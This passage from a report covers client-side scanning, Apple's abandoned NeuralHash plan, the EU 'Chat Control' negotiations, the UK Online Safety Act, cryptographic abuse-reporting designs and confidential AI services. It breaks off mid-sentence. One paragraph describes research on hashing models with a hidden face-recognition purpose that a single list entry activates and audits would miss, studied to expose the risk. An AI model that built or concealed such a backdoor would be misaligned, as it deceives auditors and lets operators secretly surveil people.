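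They also argue that scanning works less well on the phone than on a server. Offenders can reverse-engineer the scanner and test ways to evade it, or switch to an app without it. A program on one phone also cannot compare millions of accounts, as spam filters on servers do, so the provider loses much of its ability to detect patterns across requests.

The warning about wider lists has a precedent. In 2009, China required new computers to include Green Dam, which it advertised as a pornography filter. According to Abelson and colleagues, Green Dam also looked for phrases such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned spiritual movement, and reported them to the authorities. A flaw in the program let any website a user visited take over the computer. Green Dam shows that a government can misuse a scanner on people's own computers, but not how likely this was with Apple's scanner.

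### Apple's withdrawal

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, raised similar objections as soon as Apple announced its plan. Apple postponed the plan in September 2021. Fortune (2021) reported that Apple's offer of an outside auditor had not satisfied the critics, who thought the approach itself undermined encryption.

In December 2022, Apple dropped the plan. "Children can be protected without companies combing through personal data," it said in a statement quoted by Gizmodo. Apple said it would focus instead on Communication Safety, an optional parental control described in KSL NewsRadio's *Apple abandons controversial plan to check iOS devices and iCloud photos*. It also announced fully encrypted iCloud backups at the same time, according to EFF.

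Apple explained itself more fully in a letter of 31 August 2023 to Sarah Gardner, who leads the Heat Initiative, a child-protection campaign, and had asked the company to explain what it was doing about abuse images (Apple, 2023). According to AppleInsider, Apple now argued that scanning for one type of content "opens the door for bulk surveillance" and could create demand for searches of other encrypted services. Two years earlier, it had answered the same worry by promising to refuse such demands. The letter doesn't report any new test of NeuralHash, but Apple had changed its judgement about whether its promises would be enough.

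### The reply from child-protection organisations

Child-protection bodies such as the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which compiles a list of hashes in Britain as NCMEC does in the United States, reply that matching known images works and preserves privacy. Gardner told Apple that its 2021 design had made the company a global leader in user privacy.

The reply is fairly strong on accuracy, because matching known images avoids the many false flags that a classifier would produce. *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, which tests the hash in normal use and not under attack, describes such hashes as an important tool despite their limitations. Even the critics Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel cite Meta's reported false-positive rate of 0.12% after appeals in 2024, though they add that achieving this rate takes a great deal of human checking.

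Scanning on servers also finds a lot of material, even though offenders could in principle evade it. Facebook alone reported more than 20 million suspected cases in the United States in 2020, according to Abelson and colleagues. They point out that nobody publishes proper figures on how many such reports lead to investigations or convictions, so the total doesn't show how many children scanning helps.

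The reply is right that Apple's design would have revealed very little about most people, because Apple could not open any vouchers below the threshold. But the critics' main objection would apply even to a scanner that never made a mistake, because it would still find whatever its operators put on the list. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel say that client-side scanning would remain "highly problematic" even with accurate hashes, because of the risk that its uses would expand.

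### Who sets the list and who learns of a match

A scanner on a phone can leave nearly all of a person's data where it is and still be a means of surveillance. Similarly, if a hotel had a machine search every guest's suitcase and call the police only if it found an item on a secret list, most guests' belongings would remain private, but the hotel would still be searching suitcases.

Two of the child-safety features that Apple announced in August 2021 examined pictures on the device, with very different consequences. Communication Safety used a classifier to warn children about nude pictures and did not notify Apple. In the original plan, it could also notify the parents of a child under 13 who viewed or sent such a picture despite the warning. The other feature, the iCloud scanner, could lead to a report to the authorities. Even a notice to parents can do harm, and Abelson and colleagues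 give the example of a gay teenager whose parents find out from the phone.

The list matters as much as the recipient. If someone replaced the abuse images with photos from a protest, the same code would find people who had been there. To guard against this, Apple planned to publish a fingerprint of the blinded list so that users could check that they all had the same one. An auditor could also confirm that the list contained only hashes that the organisations had supplied. Neither check would show what was in the pictures, which almost nobody may legally look at. Cryptographers have since designed lists whose origin the public can verify. Apple's strongest safeguard was again its reviewers, who would see a protest photo and decline to report it. To misuse the system, a government would have to control the reviewers as well as the list. But under proposals like those in the EU and Britain,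 a law could bypass the reviewers by sending matches straight to the police.

Even an honest-looking list of images might not reveal everything a scanner does. In *Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose*, Jain, Creţu and colleagues (2023) considered a supplier of hashing software who also wanted to find one particular person. They trained ten models, each to detect copies of listed images and to secretly recognise one target's face. The models flagged about 67% of new photos of their targets, compared with about 1% for ordinary models. They detected copies as well as the ordinary models did and flagged no more innocent pictures overall.

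The supplier needed to add only one picture to the list to switch on the hidden function, and that picture could look to an auditor like any other on the list. The researchers used photos of dogs in place of illegal images. Results varied a good deal between targets, and about half of the photos that a typical model flagged as its target showed someone else. The experiment assumes that the supplier controls the program, can influence the list and sees the flagged pictures. It is not evidence that Apple or anyone else has built such a scanner, but inspecting the model and the list would probably not expose one. An auditor could catch it by testing it on photos of the target, but would first have to guess who the target was.

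## Lawmaking on the scanning of private messages

Apple could abandon its scanner because no law required one. In May 2022, while Apple's plan was on hold, the European Commission proposed a regulation that could have forced messaging companies to scan messages. Critics call it "Chat Control". It could become law only if the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed on a text. More than four years later, they still hadn't. The successive drafts show how much confidentiality each institution would give up for detection, but they aren't evidence of whether scanners work.

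### Detection orders in the 2022 proposal

ECLAG (2023), a coalition of child-protection groups that supported the proposal, describes how it would have worked. Every provider would assess the risk that people were using its service for sharing abuse images or for grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online to abuse them. The provider would then try to reduce that risk, for example through safer design or a way for users to report abuse. If a significant risk remained, a court or an independent authority could order the provider to search its users' messages.

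These detection orders could also have covered end-to-end encrypted (E2EE) services such as Signal, which would have had to check messages on users' phones. Rudl (2026) calls this the harsher form of Chat Control in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org.

The day after the Commission published its plan, organisations, companies and security experts warned in a *Joint statement on the dangers of the EU's proposed regulation* (2022) of "devastating impacts" on privacy and the security of communications. The EU's data protection bodies feared "indiscriminate scanning" of almost everyone's electronic communications, according to GRC World Forums' *'Indiscriminate Scanning'*. ECLAG replied that the many checks before an order, including court approval, made misuse of the technology "virtually impossible".

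A court would have examined the service, but not each person who used it. If 10 million people used an app and 1,000 of them shared abuse images, a single order could also lead to a search of the other 9,999,000 people's messages.

Under Article 52 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, a law may limit a right only if it respects the essence of that right and is proportionate to its aim. *Fundamental rights assessment of the framework for detection orders*, published by the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law, concludes that the proposal and some of the orders it allowed would fail on both counts. If engineers made a scanner more accurate, it would expose fewer innocent people and might therefore be more proportionate, but it would still be unlawful if reading everyone's messages destroys the essence of confidentiality.

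### Parliament and the Council reject scanning of encrypted messages

Parliament adopted a much narrower position in November 2023. It wanted every detection order to be approved by a judicial authority, limited in time, and used only as a last resort. It also excluded E2EE messages from these orders.

The governments took two years longer to agree on a negotiating position. The one the Council approved on 26 November 2025 dropped the explicit obligation to scan private messages and allowed companies to scan voluntarily. Critics questioned how voluntary this would be. Tsai (2025), in *EU Council Approves New "Chat Control" Mandate*, quotes the writer Ken Macon, who argues that the text would reward services that scan and penalise those that don't, making scanning "a business expectation".

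By the end of 2025, both institutions that had to approve the law had rejected the Commission's plan for encrypted messages. The governments reached this position only after years of trying to agree on something stronger.

### The lapse and revival of voluntary scanning

Scanning is "voluntary" for the company, but not for the people whose messages it scans. Even voluntary scanning needs a law to permit it, because the EU's ePrivacy rules require companies to keep the messages they carry confidential. Since 2021, a temporary exemption had let providers search for abuse. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) lists five companies that scan voluntarily: Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo, a social app popular with teenagers.

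The exemption was due to expire in April 2026. In March, Parliament voted on whether to keep it and in what form. According to the campaigner and former member Patrick Breyer, Parliament rejected automated assessment of unknown private content by a single vote. No extension passed in time, so the exemption lapsed. By late June, governments were considering reviving the scanning regime, a move that Euronews' *EU countries consider risky move to revive message-scanning regime* (2026) calls risky in its title.

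On 9 July, 314 members of Parliament voted against reviving the exemption and 276 voted for it, yet the revival went through. At this stage of the procedure, Parliament could stop the text only with a majority of all its members, not just of those voting, so the opponents fell 47 votes short of the 361 they needed. Cyprus Mail's *Only one Cyprus MEP votes against controls on chat platforms* (2026) calls the procedures "Byzantine-like", and Rudl describes them as a manoeuvre by Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola.

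The result is Regulation (EU) 2026/1881, which permits voluntary scanning until 3 April 2028 and expressly excludes E2EE communications. More members of Parliament voted against the regulation than for it, so its adoption does not show that Parliament had come to favour scanning. The regulation may also face trouble in court, as Rath (2026) reports in *Streit um Chatkontrolle* that an almost forgotten lawsuit over the scanning of unencrypted messages without suspicion could now succeed.

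The exclusion protects a WhatsApp message between two people but not an unencrypted direct message on another service. A user who wants to know whether a chat is protected has to find out whether it is end-to-end encrypted, which on some apps depends on a setting.

### The dispute over permanent rules

The July regulation is temporary, and negotiators from Parliament, the Council and the Commission are still trying to agree on permanent rules in meetings called trilogues. According to *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026), the Council wants to let services scan everyone's messages if they choose, while Parliament, although usually seen as the defender of privacy, wants to require them to scan suspects' messages.

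| Question | Council | Parliament |
|---|---|---|
| Whose messages may a provider search? | Any user's | Those of specific suspects |
| Who decides on a search? | The provider | A judge |
| Can a provider decline? | Yes | No, if it receives an order |
| What may it search for? | Governments disagree; at least nine want known material, new material and grooming | Known material only |
| Are E2EE messages covered? | Provisionally no, but the question has reopened | No |

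Much of this comes from a German diplomatic cable of 18 November 2026, which the anoni.net community describes in *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control negotiations* (2026). Several governments would limit scanning to known and new material, and some to known material alone. France and Hungary called grooming a red line. The cable is a German official's summary of what others said in private, so it is better evidence of the governments' demands than of Parliament's reasons.

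Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens, told Rudl that any text permitting mass surveillance would be unlawful and would not survive in court. If she is right, a compromise that keeps voluntary scanning of everyone's messages would give child-protection groups a law that judges might later strike down.

The Council has little room to compromise either. *Chat Control 2* (Alexandersson, 2026) summarises the Council's note on the trilogue of 29 September. The Irish government, which chaired the Council in the second half of 2026, had no mandate to accept Parliament's targeted orders for private messages. Some governments opposed orders against specific users, while others opposed orders that would lead to indiscriminate scanning. A few might accept safeguards on voluntary scanning, such as a search plan, a review afterwards, or a search limited to part of a service. But the Irish presidency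 insisted that no safeguard should prevent or delay scanning, which rules out requiring a judge's approval beforehand.

In November the presidency considered bypassing Parliament's negotiators and approaching the leaders of the political groups, but it told the French outlet Contexte that it hadn't contacted the leaders. Negotiators have also discussed combining the two models, so that companies could keep scanning everyone and would also have to obey detection orders. Konstantin Macher of Digitale Gesellschaft, a German digital rights group, told Reuter that this was ridiculous. He argued that doing both is not a compromise between mass surveillance and targeted measures.

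### Encrypted messages return to the negotiations

Until the end of November, end-to-end encrypted (E2EE) messages looked safe from scanning. The three institutions had provisionally agreed to leave them out, and according to a Council document from July, Parliament would not discuss detection unless the text protected them. France's representative described this as a concession the governments had already made.

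On 1 December, Contexte published a leaked document on the latest positions. The German Bar Association concluded from the new proposals that the Irish presidency wanted to delete the explicit protection of end-to-end encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. Reuter reports that the association warned this could make client-side scanning possible.

Leaving out the sentence that excludes encrypted messages could make a large difference. Suppose the company behind an encrypted messenger wants to check pictures on users' phones before the app encrypts them. If the text excludes encrypted messages from the exemption to the confidentiality rules, the company has no permission to do this. If the text doesn't mention encryption, the company can argue that the exemption covers all messages, even though nobody ordered it to scan and no legislator openly voted for scanning encrypted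 chats. A court might not accept that argument, and the final wording may still change.

The governments' ambassadors met on 2 December to discuss the file. Reuter wrote that day that it was far from certain that the talks would finish on time. The next trilogue is due on 8 December. If the talks fail, the July regulation and its protection of E2EE messages stay in force until April 2028. Opponents and supporters of scanning can therefore both wait longer than they could in the spring.

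Ministries within a government do not always agree on scanning. A German campaign coalition reminded the justice minister, Stefanie Hubig, that in 2025 her government had ruled out scanning without suspicion, and complained that the interior ministry was now supporting a voluntary form of it in Brussels.

### The scientists' letter and the child-protection groups

The new proposal prompted an open letter, *Concerns of scientists and researchers Regarding the Proposed Detection Measures* (2026), which 594 people in 34 countries had signed by 1 December. Signatories needed a doctorate or its equivalent. The letter, at least the fifth of its kind since July 2023, supports Parliament's view that companies should scan only suspects whom a judicial authority has identified.

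The letter's signatories write that every widely used perceptual hash is less precise and less secure than its makers claimed, and that an attacker could exploit this to falsely accuse hundreds of thousands of users. They know of no research suggesting that anyone can yet build a reliable system for detecting new material or grooming with an error rate below a few percent. They expect scanning at that rate to expose the intimate information of millions of innocent people.

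Leblanc-Albarel signed the letter and her co-author Preneel is its press contact in Belgium, so it is not wholly independent confirmation of their tests of PhotoDNA and NeuralHash. The number of signatures shows how widely specialists share the concern, but it adds no new measurement.

The letter's other objections would apply even if the scanners improved. The signatories argue that client-side scanning breaks the promise of end-to-end encryption. They compare it to a camera in every living room that forwards footage of possible domestic disputes to the police. They also fear that governments would search for memes that mock them. They consider sexting a normal part of growing up and fear that scanning would make teenagers feel watched.

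The comparison with the camera slightly overstates how intrusive a scanner for known images is, since it would ignore nearly everything people send. It fits a grooming detector better, because software can recognise grooming only by interpreting what people write to each other.

Child-protection groups focus on victims who go undetected, and some want detection to go beyond matching known images, the practice the Internet Watch Foundation defends. In December 2025, a coalition of children's rights advocates called for a permanent legal basis for voluntary detection of every form of abuse, including grooming. In July 2026, the Children's Rights Alliance urged Ireland to use its EU presidency to secure lasting rules, according to Murphy (2026), in *Ireland urged to push permanent EU online child sexual abuse detection rules*.

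The foundation and the scientists can both be right about known images, since hash matching catches careless offenders even if careful ones evade it. The dispute over grooming is harder to settle because there is no list of known material to compare messages with.

The case for scanning has also changed since 2022. ECLAG defended the original proposal on the grounds that a court order would precede any search. The Council's version relies on voluntary scanning, which requires no court order, so that defence doesn't apply to it.

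### What the reporting figures can show

*Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control negotiations* cites a Digitale Gesellschaft representative who says the Commission's own assessment of voluntary scanning gives no clear answer on whether mass scanning is proportionate. This is an opponent's reading, but the Commission wants to make voluntary scanning permanent, and a clear finding that mass scanning is proportionate would have helped its case.

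People usually cite the number of reports that companies send to the authorities, but that number is a poor guide to whether scanning is proportionate. In an invented example, a messaging service files 10,000 reports in a year. Of these, 5,000 are copies of one video that people forwarded in disgust, and 2,000 show nothing illegal. The police investigate the other 3,000 and identify 150 suspects, 100 of whom they already knew about. Scanning has led them to 50 new suspects, but a minister could truthfully announce 10,000 reports. Judging proportionality requires real figures of this kind, along with the number of innocent people whose private pictures a stranger looked at.

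Reports that reviewers have confirmed show that people share abuse images on a service, and they set a minimum for how many. They don't show whether abuse is rising. Even if its users behave as before, a service's reports will fall if it introduces E2EE and rise if it buys better scanning software. The Commission's representative said in November that legal uncertainty kept some providers from searching on a large scale across the EU, so a service may have few reports because it isn't searching for the images.

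Anecdotes have similar limits. Spain's representative told the other governments that Spanish organisations had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok. If outside organisations could find the videos, TikTok could presumably have found them too, without reading anyone's private messages.

The gap between April and July 2026 might provide better evidence. If some providers stopped scanning in those months, the police could compare how many children they identified before, during and after the gap. Counting reports would not be enough, because reports would likely fall when scanning stopped.

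### The United Kingdom's unused power

Britain went further than the EU in its legislation. Its Online Safety Act of 2023 allows the regulator, Ofcom, to require a service to use approved technology to find child abuse material, including in private messages, and makes no exception for E2EE. While the bill was still in Parliament, the government conceded that it would not enforce these clauses until this was technologically possible. Statewatch's *Statement to EU countries*, by groups campaigning against the EU proposal, says this "is likely to be never".

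The concession protects British users less than the EU's July regulation does. The EU regulation excludes encrypted messages regardless of the state of technology. In Britain the power already exists, and a future government could decide that the technology was ready without asking Parliament for new powers.

In 2023, researchers at REPHRAIN, a British research centre on online privacy and harm, evaluated tools for detecting abuse material. The University of Bristol reports that they found no documented, ethically responsible test datasets for such tools, and few details of the makers' experiments because of commercial secrecy. Claudia Peersman, who led the evaluation, said that her team strongly supports developing automated detection.

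## Cryptographic designs for detecting abuse in encrypted content

Cryptographers have proposed many ways to deal with abuse in end-to-end encrypted (E2EE) messages without letting the service read everything. In *SoK*, Scheffler and Mayer (2023) reviewed 119 papers on the subject and sorted the designs by what the service learns. With "full client privacy", the service learns nothing new. A spam filter on the recipient's phone can work this way, by moving a message to another folder without reporting it to anyone. With "partial client privacy", the service or another outsider can read only one kind of message, such as pictures that match a list.

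Judging such a design requires knowing whether it reveals only what it is supposed to, whether it finds harm that nobody in the conversation reports, and whether outsiders can check the rules it enforces.

### Message franking

Suppose Alex sends Sam the message "I know where you live" on an encrypted app. Sam can send the company a screenshot, but anyone can fake one, and the company never saw the original. Message franking lets Sam prove that the message is real. Facebook's *Messenger Secret Conversations* (2016) describes the version built for Messenger's optional encrypted mode.

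It uses HMAC, a function that combines a secret number with a text to produce a short fingerprint. Changing one letter of the text changes the whole fingerprint, and nobody can recover the text from the fingerprint.

1. **Commitment.** Alex's phone picks a random number n and computes a tag from n and the message m: T = HMAC(n, m). It encrypts m and n together for Sam and sends Facebook the ciphertext and the tag. The tag commits Alex to the exact wording without revealing it.
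2. **Server tag.** Facebook adds the context c, such as the sender, the recipient and the time, and computes a second tag with a key K that only Facebook has: R = HMAC(K, T and c). It passes everything except K on to Sam's phone.
3. **Check on arrival.** Sam's phone decrypts m and n and recomputes T. If the result differs from the tag that Alex sent, the phone discards the message without displaying it.
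4. **Report.** If Sam reports the message, the phone sends Facebook m, n, c and R.
5. **Verification.** Facebook computes T from m and n, and then R from T and c. If its R equals the one in the report, the message came from Alex's device.

If Sam adds "and I will burn it down" before reporting the message, Facebook computes a different T, which doesn't match R. Alex can't escape a report by attaching a false tag, because Sam's phone would discard the message. Without the random number, Facebook could guess the message by computing the tags for "yes", "no" and a million other likely messages and looking for a match.

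The tag must tie the sender to exactly one message, and Grubbs, Lu and Ristenpart (2017) identified the kind of encryption that guarantees this. In *Fast Message Franking* (2019), Dodis, Grubbs and colleagues found a flaw in Facebook's franking of attachments that let a malicious user send an objectionable image and defeat the reporting system.

Facebook learns the reported message and who sent it, but nothing about unreported messages. *Outside Looking In* (2022) argues that this respects end-to-end encryption, since a participant in the conversation chooses to share the message. It adds that franking can protect someone who receives an illegal image, by proving that they did not create the message. But Alex gives up some deniability. On an ordinary encrypted app, nobody can prove cryptographically who wrote a message. With franking, Facebook can verify that Alex did, though outsiders can't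 check this without K. They have to take Facebook's word for it, because anyone who holds K could also produce a valid tag for a message Alex never sent.

Facebook's franking also verifies each message separately. If Alex and Sam were joking about a board game, "I will destroy you" would look much worse without the surrounding messages. *Transcript Franking for Encrypted Messaging* (2025) extends the method to reports of several messages from a conversation. More context helps the moderator but exposes more of what the reporter wrote, which is the concern in the title of *Is Reporting Worth the Sacrifice of Revealing What I Have Sent?* (2023).

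### Tracing a forwarded message

Franking identifies only the person who sent the message to the reporter. If Carla reports a false rumour that a neighbour kidnaps children, the company learns that Ben sent it to her, but not that Ana made it up and sent it to Ben. *Traceback for End-to-End Encrypted Messaging* (Tyagi, Miers and Ristenpart, 2019) describes a way to trace the rumour back to Ana.

Each time someone sends or forwards a message, the two phones share a new tracing key, and the sender's phone adds a row to a table on the company's server. The row has a label, which is a fingerprint of the key and the message, and an encrypted entry, which contains the previous key:

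| Who sends it | Label | Encrypted entry |
|---|---|---|
| Ana to Ben, with key k₁ | F(k₁, m) | k₀, locked with k₁ |
| Ben to Carla, with key k₂ | F(k₂, m) | k₁, locked with k₂ |

When Carla reports the rumour, her phone sends the company m and k₂. The company computes F(k₂, m), finds Ben's row and unlocks k₁. It then computes F(k₁, m), finds Ana's row and unlocks k₀, a random number that Ana's phone generated because she had no previous key. No row has the label F(k₀, m), so the trail starts with Ana.

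Until someone reports the message, the company sees only labels and entries that it can't read, and Carla can't tell where Ben got the rumour. A second version, tree traceback, also traces the message forward to other recipients so that the company can warn them.

Tracing requires little computation and storage. In Tyagi and colleagues' tests, a phone needed less than 50 microseconds to create and check the tracing data, and the server needed less than 100 microseconds for each step of a trace. A service with a billion messages a day would add about two terabytes to its table each month. At WhatsApp's 2020 volume of about 100 billion messages a day, the table would grow by about 200 terabytes a month.

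Tracing cannot falsely show that Ben sent a message, but it can still mislead. If Ben copies the rumour into a new message instead of forwarding it, the trace ends with him. That is fair if he is hiding Ana's role, but someone who innocently pastes in a rumour from a website will also look like its author. *Thinking about traceability* (2021), a post on a cryptography blog about India's demand for such a system, doubts that it would catch any criminal who tries to avoid being traced.

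A trace can also expose people who have done nothing wrong. If a nurse sends a journalist proof that her hospital hides deaths, and the document spreads, any later recipient can report it and let the company find her. Tracing works whether or not the message is harmful. Tyagi and colleagues ask whether people could abuse it to silence valuable speech, and suggest requiring several reports or a moderator's decision before a trace. The scheme in Peale, Eskandarian and Boneh's *Secure Complaint-Enabled Source-Tracking for Encrypted Messaging* reveals less, because it identifies the original sender but not the people who forwarded the message. It would protect Ben and the journalist, but the company could still identify the nurse.

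### Tracing that needs several parties to agree

Newer designs restrict which messages a company can trace. *How to Trace Viral Content in End-to-End Encrypted Messaging* (Branco, Green and colleagues, 2025) proposes identifying the originator only when a message has travelled along a long chain of forwards. *Abuse Resistant Traceability with Minimal Trust for Encrypted Messaging Systems* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing the power to trace among several organisations.

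In one design, the originator's identity travels with the message under layers of encryption. Several different recipients must report the message before the company can pass it to a regulator, such as a child-safety organisation. The regulator checks whether the message is on its secret list of forbidden content. If it is, an independent moderator reviews it, and the company can uncover the originator only after the moderator approves.

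Wang and colleagues prove that nobody can trace an innocent message as long as one of the company, the regulator, the moderator or the recipients is honest, even if all the others conspire. This also lets any of them block a justified trace. A threat sent to one person would never collect enough reports to be traced, so the victim would still need franking.

The proof also depends on the definition of "innocent". Wang and colleagues define a message as innocent if it fails at least one of the conditions for a trace. If a government controlled both the regulator and the moderator, it could list a joke about the president. Once enough people reported the joke, the system would identify its author without breaking any mathematical guarantee.

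The scheme adds about 1.3 milliseconds of computing time and less than 1.7 kilobytes of data to each message. When Wang and colleagues built it into Signal's software, average delivery time rose from 77.9 to 80.4 milliseconds. Storage is a bigger burden, since a list of 10 million items would take up 320 megabytes on every phone.

### Private matching against a hash list

All of these designs depend on a user report. To find abuse images that both sender and recipient want, a service has to look for them itself. If each phone sent the service a hash of every picture, the service could look for these images, but it could also hash any political meme and find everyone who had shared it. Scheffler and Mayer reject such schemes as incompatible with E2EE.

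Private hash matching aims to reveal only the matches and keep the list of hashes secret, as in Apple's design. *Identifying harmful media in end-to-end encrypted communication* (Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2021) presents protocols for this, designed at about the same time as Apple's.

Scheffler and Mayer distinguish the pictures that the system is meant to find, C̃, from those it actually flags, C. Encryption protects only what is outside C, so the privacy promise depends on how closely C resembles C̃. The two can differ by accident or because someone has tampered with the list. In the worst case, the list would match everything and users would have no encryption.

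Even accidental false matches add up on a large service. People sent an estimated 4.5 billion pictures a day on WhatsApp in 2017. At the error rate that Apple measured for NeuralHash, three in 100 million, the service would wrongly flag about 135 innocent pictures a day. At one in 1,000, a rate that Scheffler and Mayer cite for other perceptual hashes, it would wrongly flag 4.5 million.

Speed is less of an obstacle. In the systems reviewed, exact matching typically took a millisecond to two seconds per item, and perceptual matching took about the same. Classifiers, which could look for new material, typically took half a second to ten seconds per item and wrongly flagged 1% to 10% of innocent items.

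Matching can find known material that nobody reports, but only if the people sharing it don't take precautions. Two people who agree on a password can encrypt a picture themselves before putting it into the app. Scheffler and Mayer point out that a scanner able to recognize the encrypted picture would have to be able to break encryption in general.

*Content-Oblivious Trust and Safety Techniques* (Pfefferkorn, 2022) reports that Kulshrestha and Mayer came to regard their own system as dangerous. Like Apple's system, any such system is open to the objection that someone could add other pictures to the secret list.

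### Public checks on a secret list

*Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2023) addresses part of this objection with three protocols that let people check a list without seeing the images behind it.

One design shows who approved the list. Several child-safety groups sign it together, which they can do only if enough of them agree. If the rule requires three groups out of five, a government that wanted to add a protest photo would have to deceive or pressure three groups, and secretly pressuring the messaging company would not be enough.

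Another design lets the service prove that a particular picture is not on the list. A newspaper could ask about a famous photo of a demonstration and verify the answer without learning anything else about the list.

The last ensures that people whose pictures matched eventually find out that someone else has seen the pictures. The notice comes after a delay, which gives the police time to investigate a real offender. An innocent person would at least learn of the mistake and could complain.

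These checks make it harder to misuse the list secretly, but they don't show what is in the pictures. The signature proves only that the groups approved an entry, so the public still has to trust their judgement. A proof of absence helps only with pictures that someone thinks to ask about. If the secret police want to find whoever holds an unpublished photo of a dissidents' meeting, no newspaper will know to ask about it. The checks also don't examine the hash program, so they would not expose a hidden second purpose like the face recognition that Jain and colleagues built into theirs. Nor do they resolve the objection to searching everyone's messages against any list, even one that contains only what it should.

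Wang and colleagues raise a different objection, that auditors must see the forbidden material to check it. In their design, a moderator reviews only messages that have already matched an entry on the list. Fewer people therefore see fewer images, but an improper entry can go unnoticed until it produces a match. The objection is also weaker if the auditors are child-safety groups that already handle such images.

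Few designs offer any public check. Scheffler and Mayer found 82 in which users had to rely on a promise or on secret information held by the server. About half mentioned the need for transparency, but only four included a concrete proposal for it. Many of the designs that used a trusted execution environment (TEE) mentioned attestation, but only one let anyone other than the server verify it, so the rest offered no assurance to the people whose messages were being examined.

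### Metadata and user reports

Services can also detect abuse without scanning what people write. An account that is one day old and sends 500 messages an hour to strangers is probably sending spam, whatever the messages contain. Pfefferkorn calls such methods "content-oblivious". She also counts user reports as content-oblivious, because the company sees the content only when someone reports it.

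Between April and June 2021, she surveyed online services about how they detect abuse. She contacted 58 people and analysed answers from 13, who represented 11 organisations. Their services included WhatsApp, Messenger, Instagram and a discussion site with about 2,000 monthly users. All 13 relied on reports from users or other outsiders, while nine used metadata and nine scanned content automatically.

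She asked which method was most useful against each of 12 kinds of abuse. User reports came first for nine of them. The answers for some of the 12 were:

| Kind of abuse | Scanning | Metadata | User reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Hate speech | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Phishing or malware | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Spam | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Grooming and similar child exploitation | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Child abuse images | 7 | 0 | 2 |

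Four of the services didn't scan content, so they had little reason to rank scanning first. Among the nine that did, user reports still led for seven kinds of abuse, including harassment and terrorism. Scanning led for child abuse images, grooming, and phishing and malware. If these judgements are right, a service that adopts E2EE loses little of its ability to detect harassment but much of its ability to detect child abuse images.

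The survey is too small to represent the whole industry. Pfefferkorn found many of the participants through her own contacts, most were American, and she didn't define "most useful". She also notes that the answers are hard to reconcile with other companies' public statements. YouTube, for example, said automated systems flagged the vast majority of its spam comments, though such systems may use metadata as well as content.

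Many recipients of child abuse images want them, which is one reason user reports could be weak against this material. But Pfefferkorn cites a small Facebook study in which people who shared such images without malicious intent, for example out of outrage, outnumbered malicious sharers by three to one. Some recipients would presumably report the images if it were easy. Only eight of the 12 services with an in-app reporting tool let users report child abuse images, while 11 let them report spam.

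More reports also mean more bad reports. When Twitter let users in three countries report misinformation, only about 10% of the reports were worth acting on.

Metadata can help a company narrow its search for abuse but is seldom enough to confirm it. Several services told Pfefferkorn that a suspicious pattern prompts a human moderator to investigate. On an encrypted service, the moderator can't read the messages, so the company has to act on the pattern alone or wait for a report. The company also has to keep records of who contacts whom and when, and these records can be sensitive.

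### How the designs compare

| Design | What the company learns | How it could expose more | Does it find unreported harm? | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message franking | A reported message and its sender | A faulty or dishonest app | No | The method, but not the moderators' decisions |
| Traceback | The reported message and everyone who passed it along | A report of a harmless message | No | The method, but not the reasons for a trace |
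| Tracing with several approvals | The originator of a listed message that several people reported | Collusion over what to list | No | The method, but not the list |
| Private hash matching | Pictures that match the list | False matches or a dishonest list | Yes, if the material is known | Very little |
| Matching with public verification | Pictures that match the list | False matches, or approval of an improper entry | Yes, if the material is known | Who approved the list, and whether a given picture is absent |
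| Metadata analysis | Who contacts whom, when and how often | Leaks or misuse of these records | Sometimes, if the pattern is unusual | Very little, unless the company publishes its rules |

### Why user reports work poorly for chatbots

User reports work on a messaging app because abuse often reaches someone who doesn't want it, but a chatbot conversation may include no such person. If a would-be poisoner asks the medical chatbot how much of a common drug would kill an adult, he won't report himself, and his intended victim has never seen the conversation. The same problem arises when two people willingly exchange abuse images, although one of them might later report the other, while the poisoner has no accomplice who could report him.

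Reports are more useful when the chatbot is at fault rather than the user. Franking could help here, with the chatbot in Alex's place and the user in Sam's. The father who received the wrong dose of acetaminophen could prove that the chatbot had recommended 330 milligrams and that he had not doctored a screenshot, but he would first have to realise that the dose was wrong.

The company could program the chatbot to report suspicious users, but that would be automated scanning, with the familiar problems of false alarms and of who sets the rules. A hash list would help only with known pictures that users upload, not with a poisoner's question, which can be phrased in countless ways. Metadata would reveal a script that sends 10,000 requests an hour, but it would not distinguish a poisoner who asks three questions in an evening from any other customer.

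## AI services whose operator cannot read the conversation

Apple, Google and Meta have each built an AI service in which they say their own staff cannot read users' conversations. All three run the model inside trusted execution environments (TEEs), so the software on the server can process a user's question without the company reading it.

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for the models on its phones. At first it ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's data centres. In June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that some new features would run on Google Cloud. Google engineers Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) explain in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that these servers combine Intel processors and NVIDIA graphics chips, both with TEE features, and a Google security chip that helps check the machine as it starts up. InfoQ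 (2026) reports that Apple is also keeping its own servers running. A request that goes to Google Cloud therefore depends on Intel, NVIDIA and Google as well as Apple.

Google has a service of its own, Private AI Compute, which runs its Gemini models on chips it designed.

Meta's Private Processing began in 2025 with two WhatsApp features, one that summarises unread messages and one that suggests wording. On 13 May 2026, Meta announced that it would extend the system to whole conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI, under the name Incognito Chat. Until then, questions to Meta AI on WhatsApp had reached Meta's servers in readable form, even though messages between people were end-to-end encrypted (Christakis and Swire, *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, 2026).

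### One question to Incognito Chat

Suppose the patient who takes warfarin asks Incognito Chat whether she can take ibuprofen. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a technical paper that the company last updated in October 2026, describes what happens to a request like hers:

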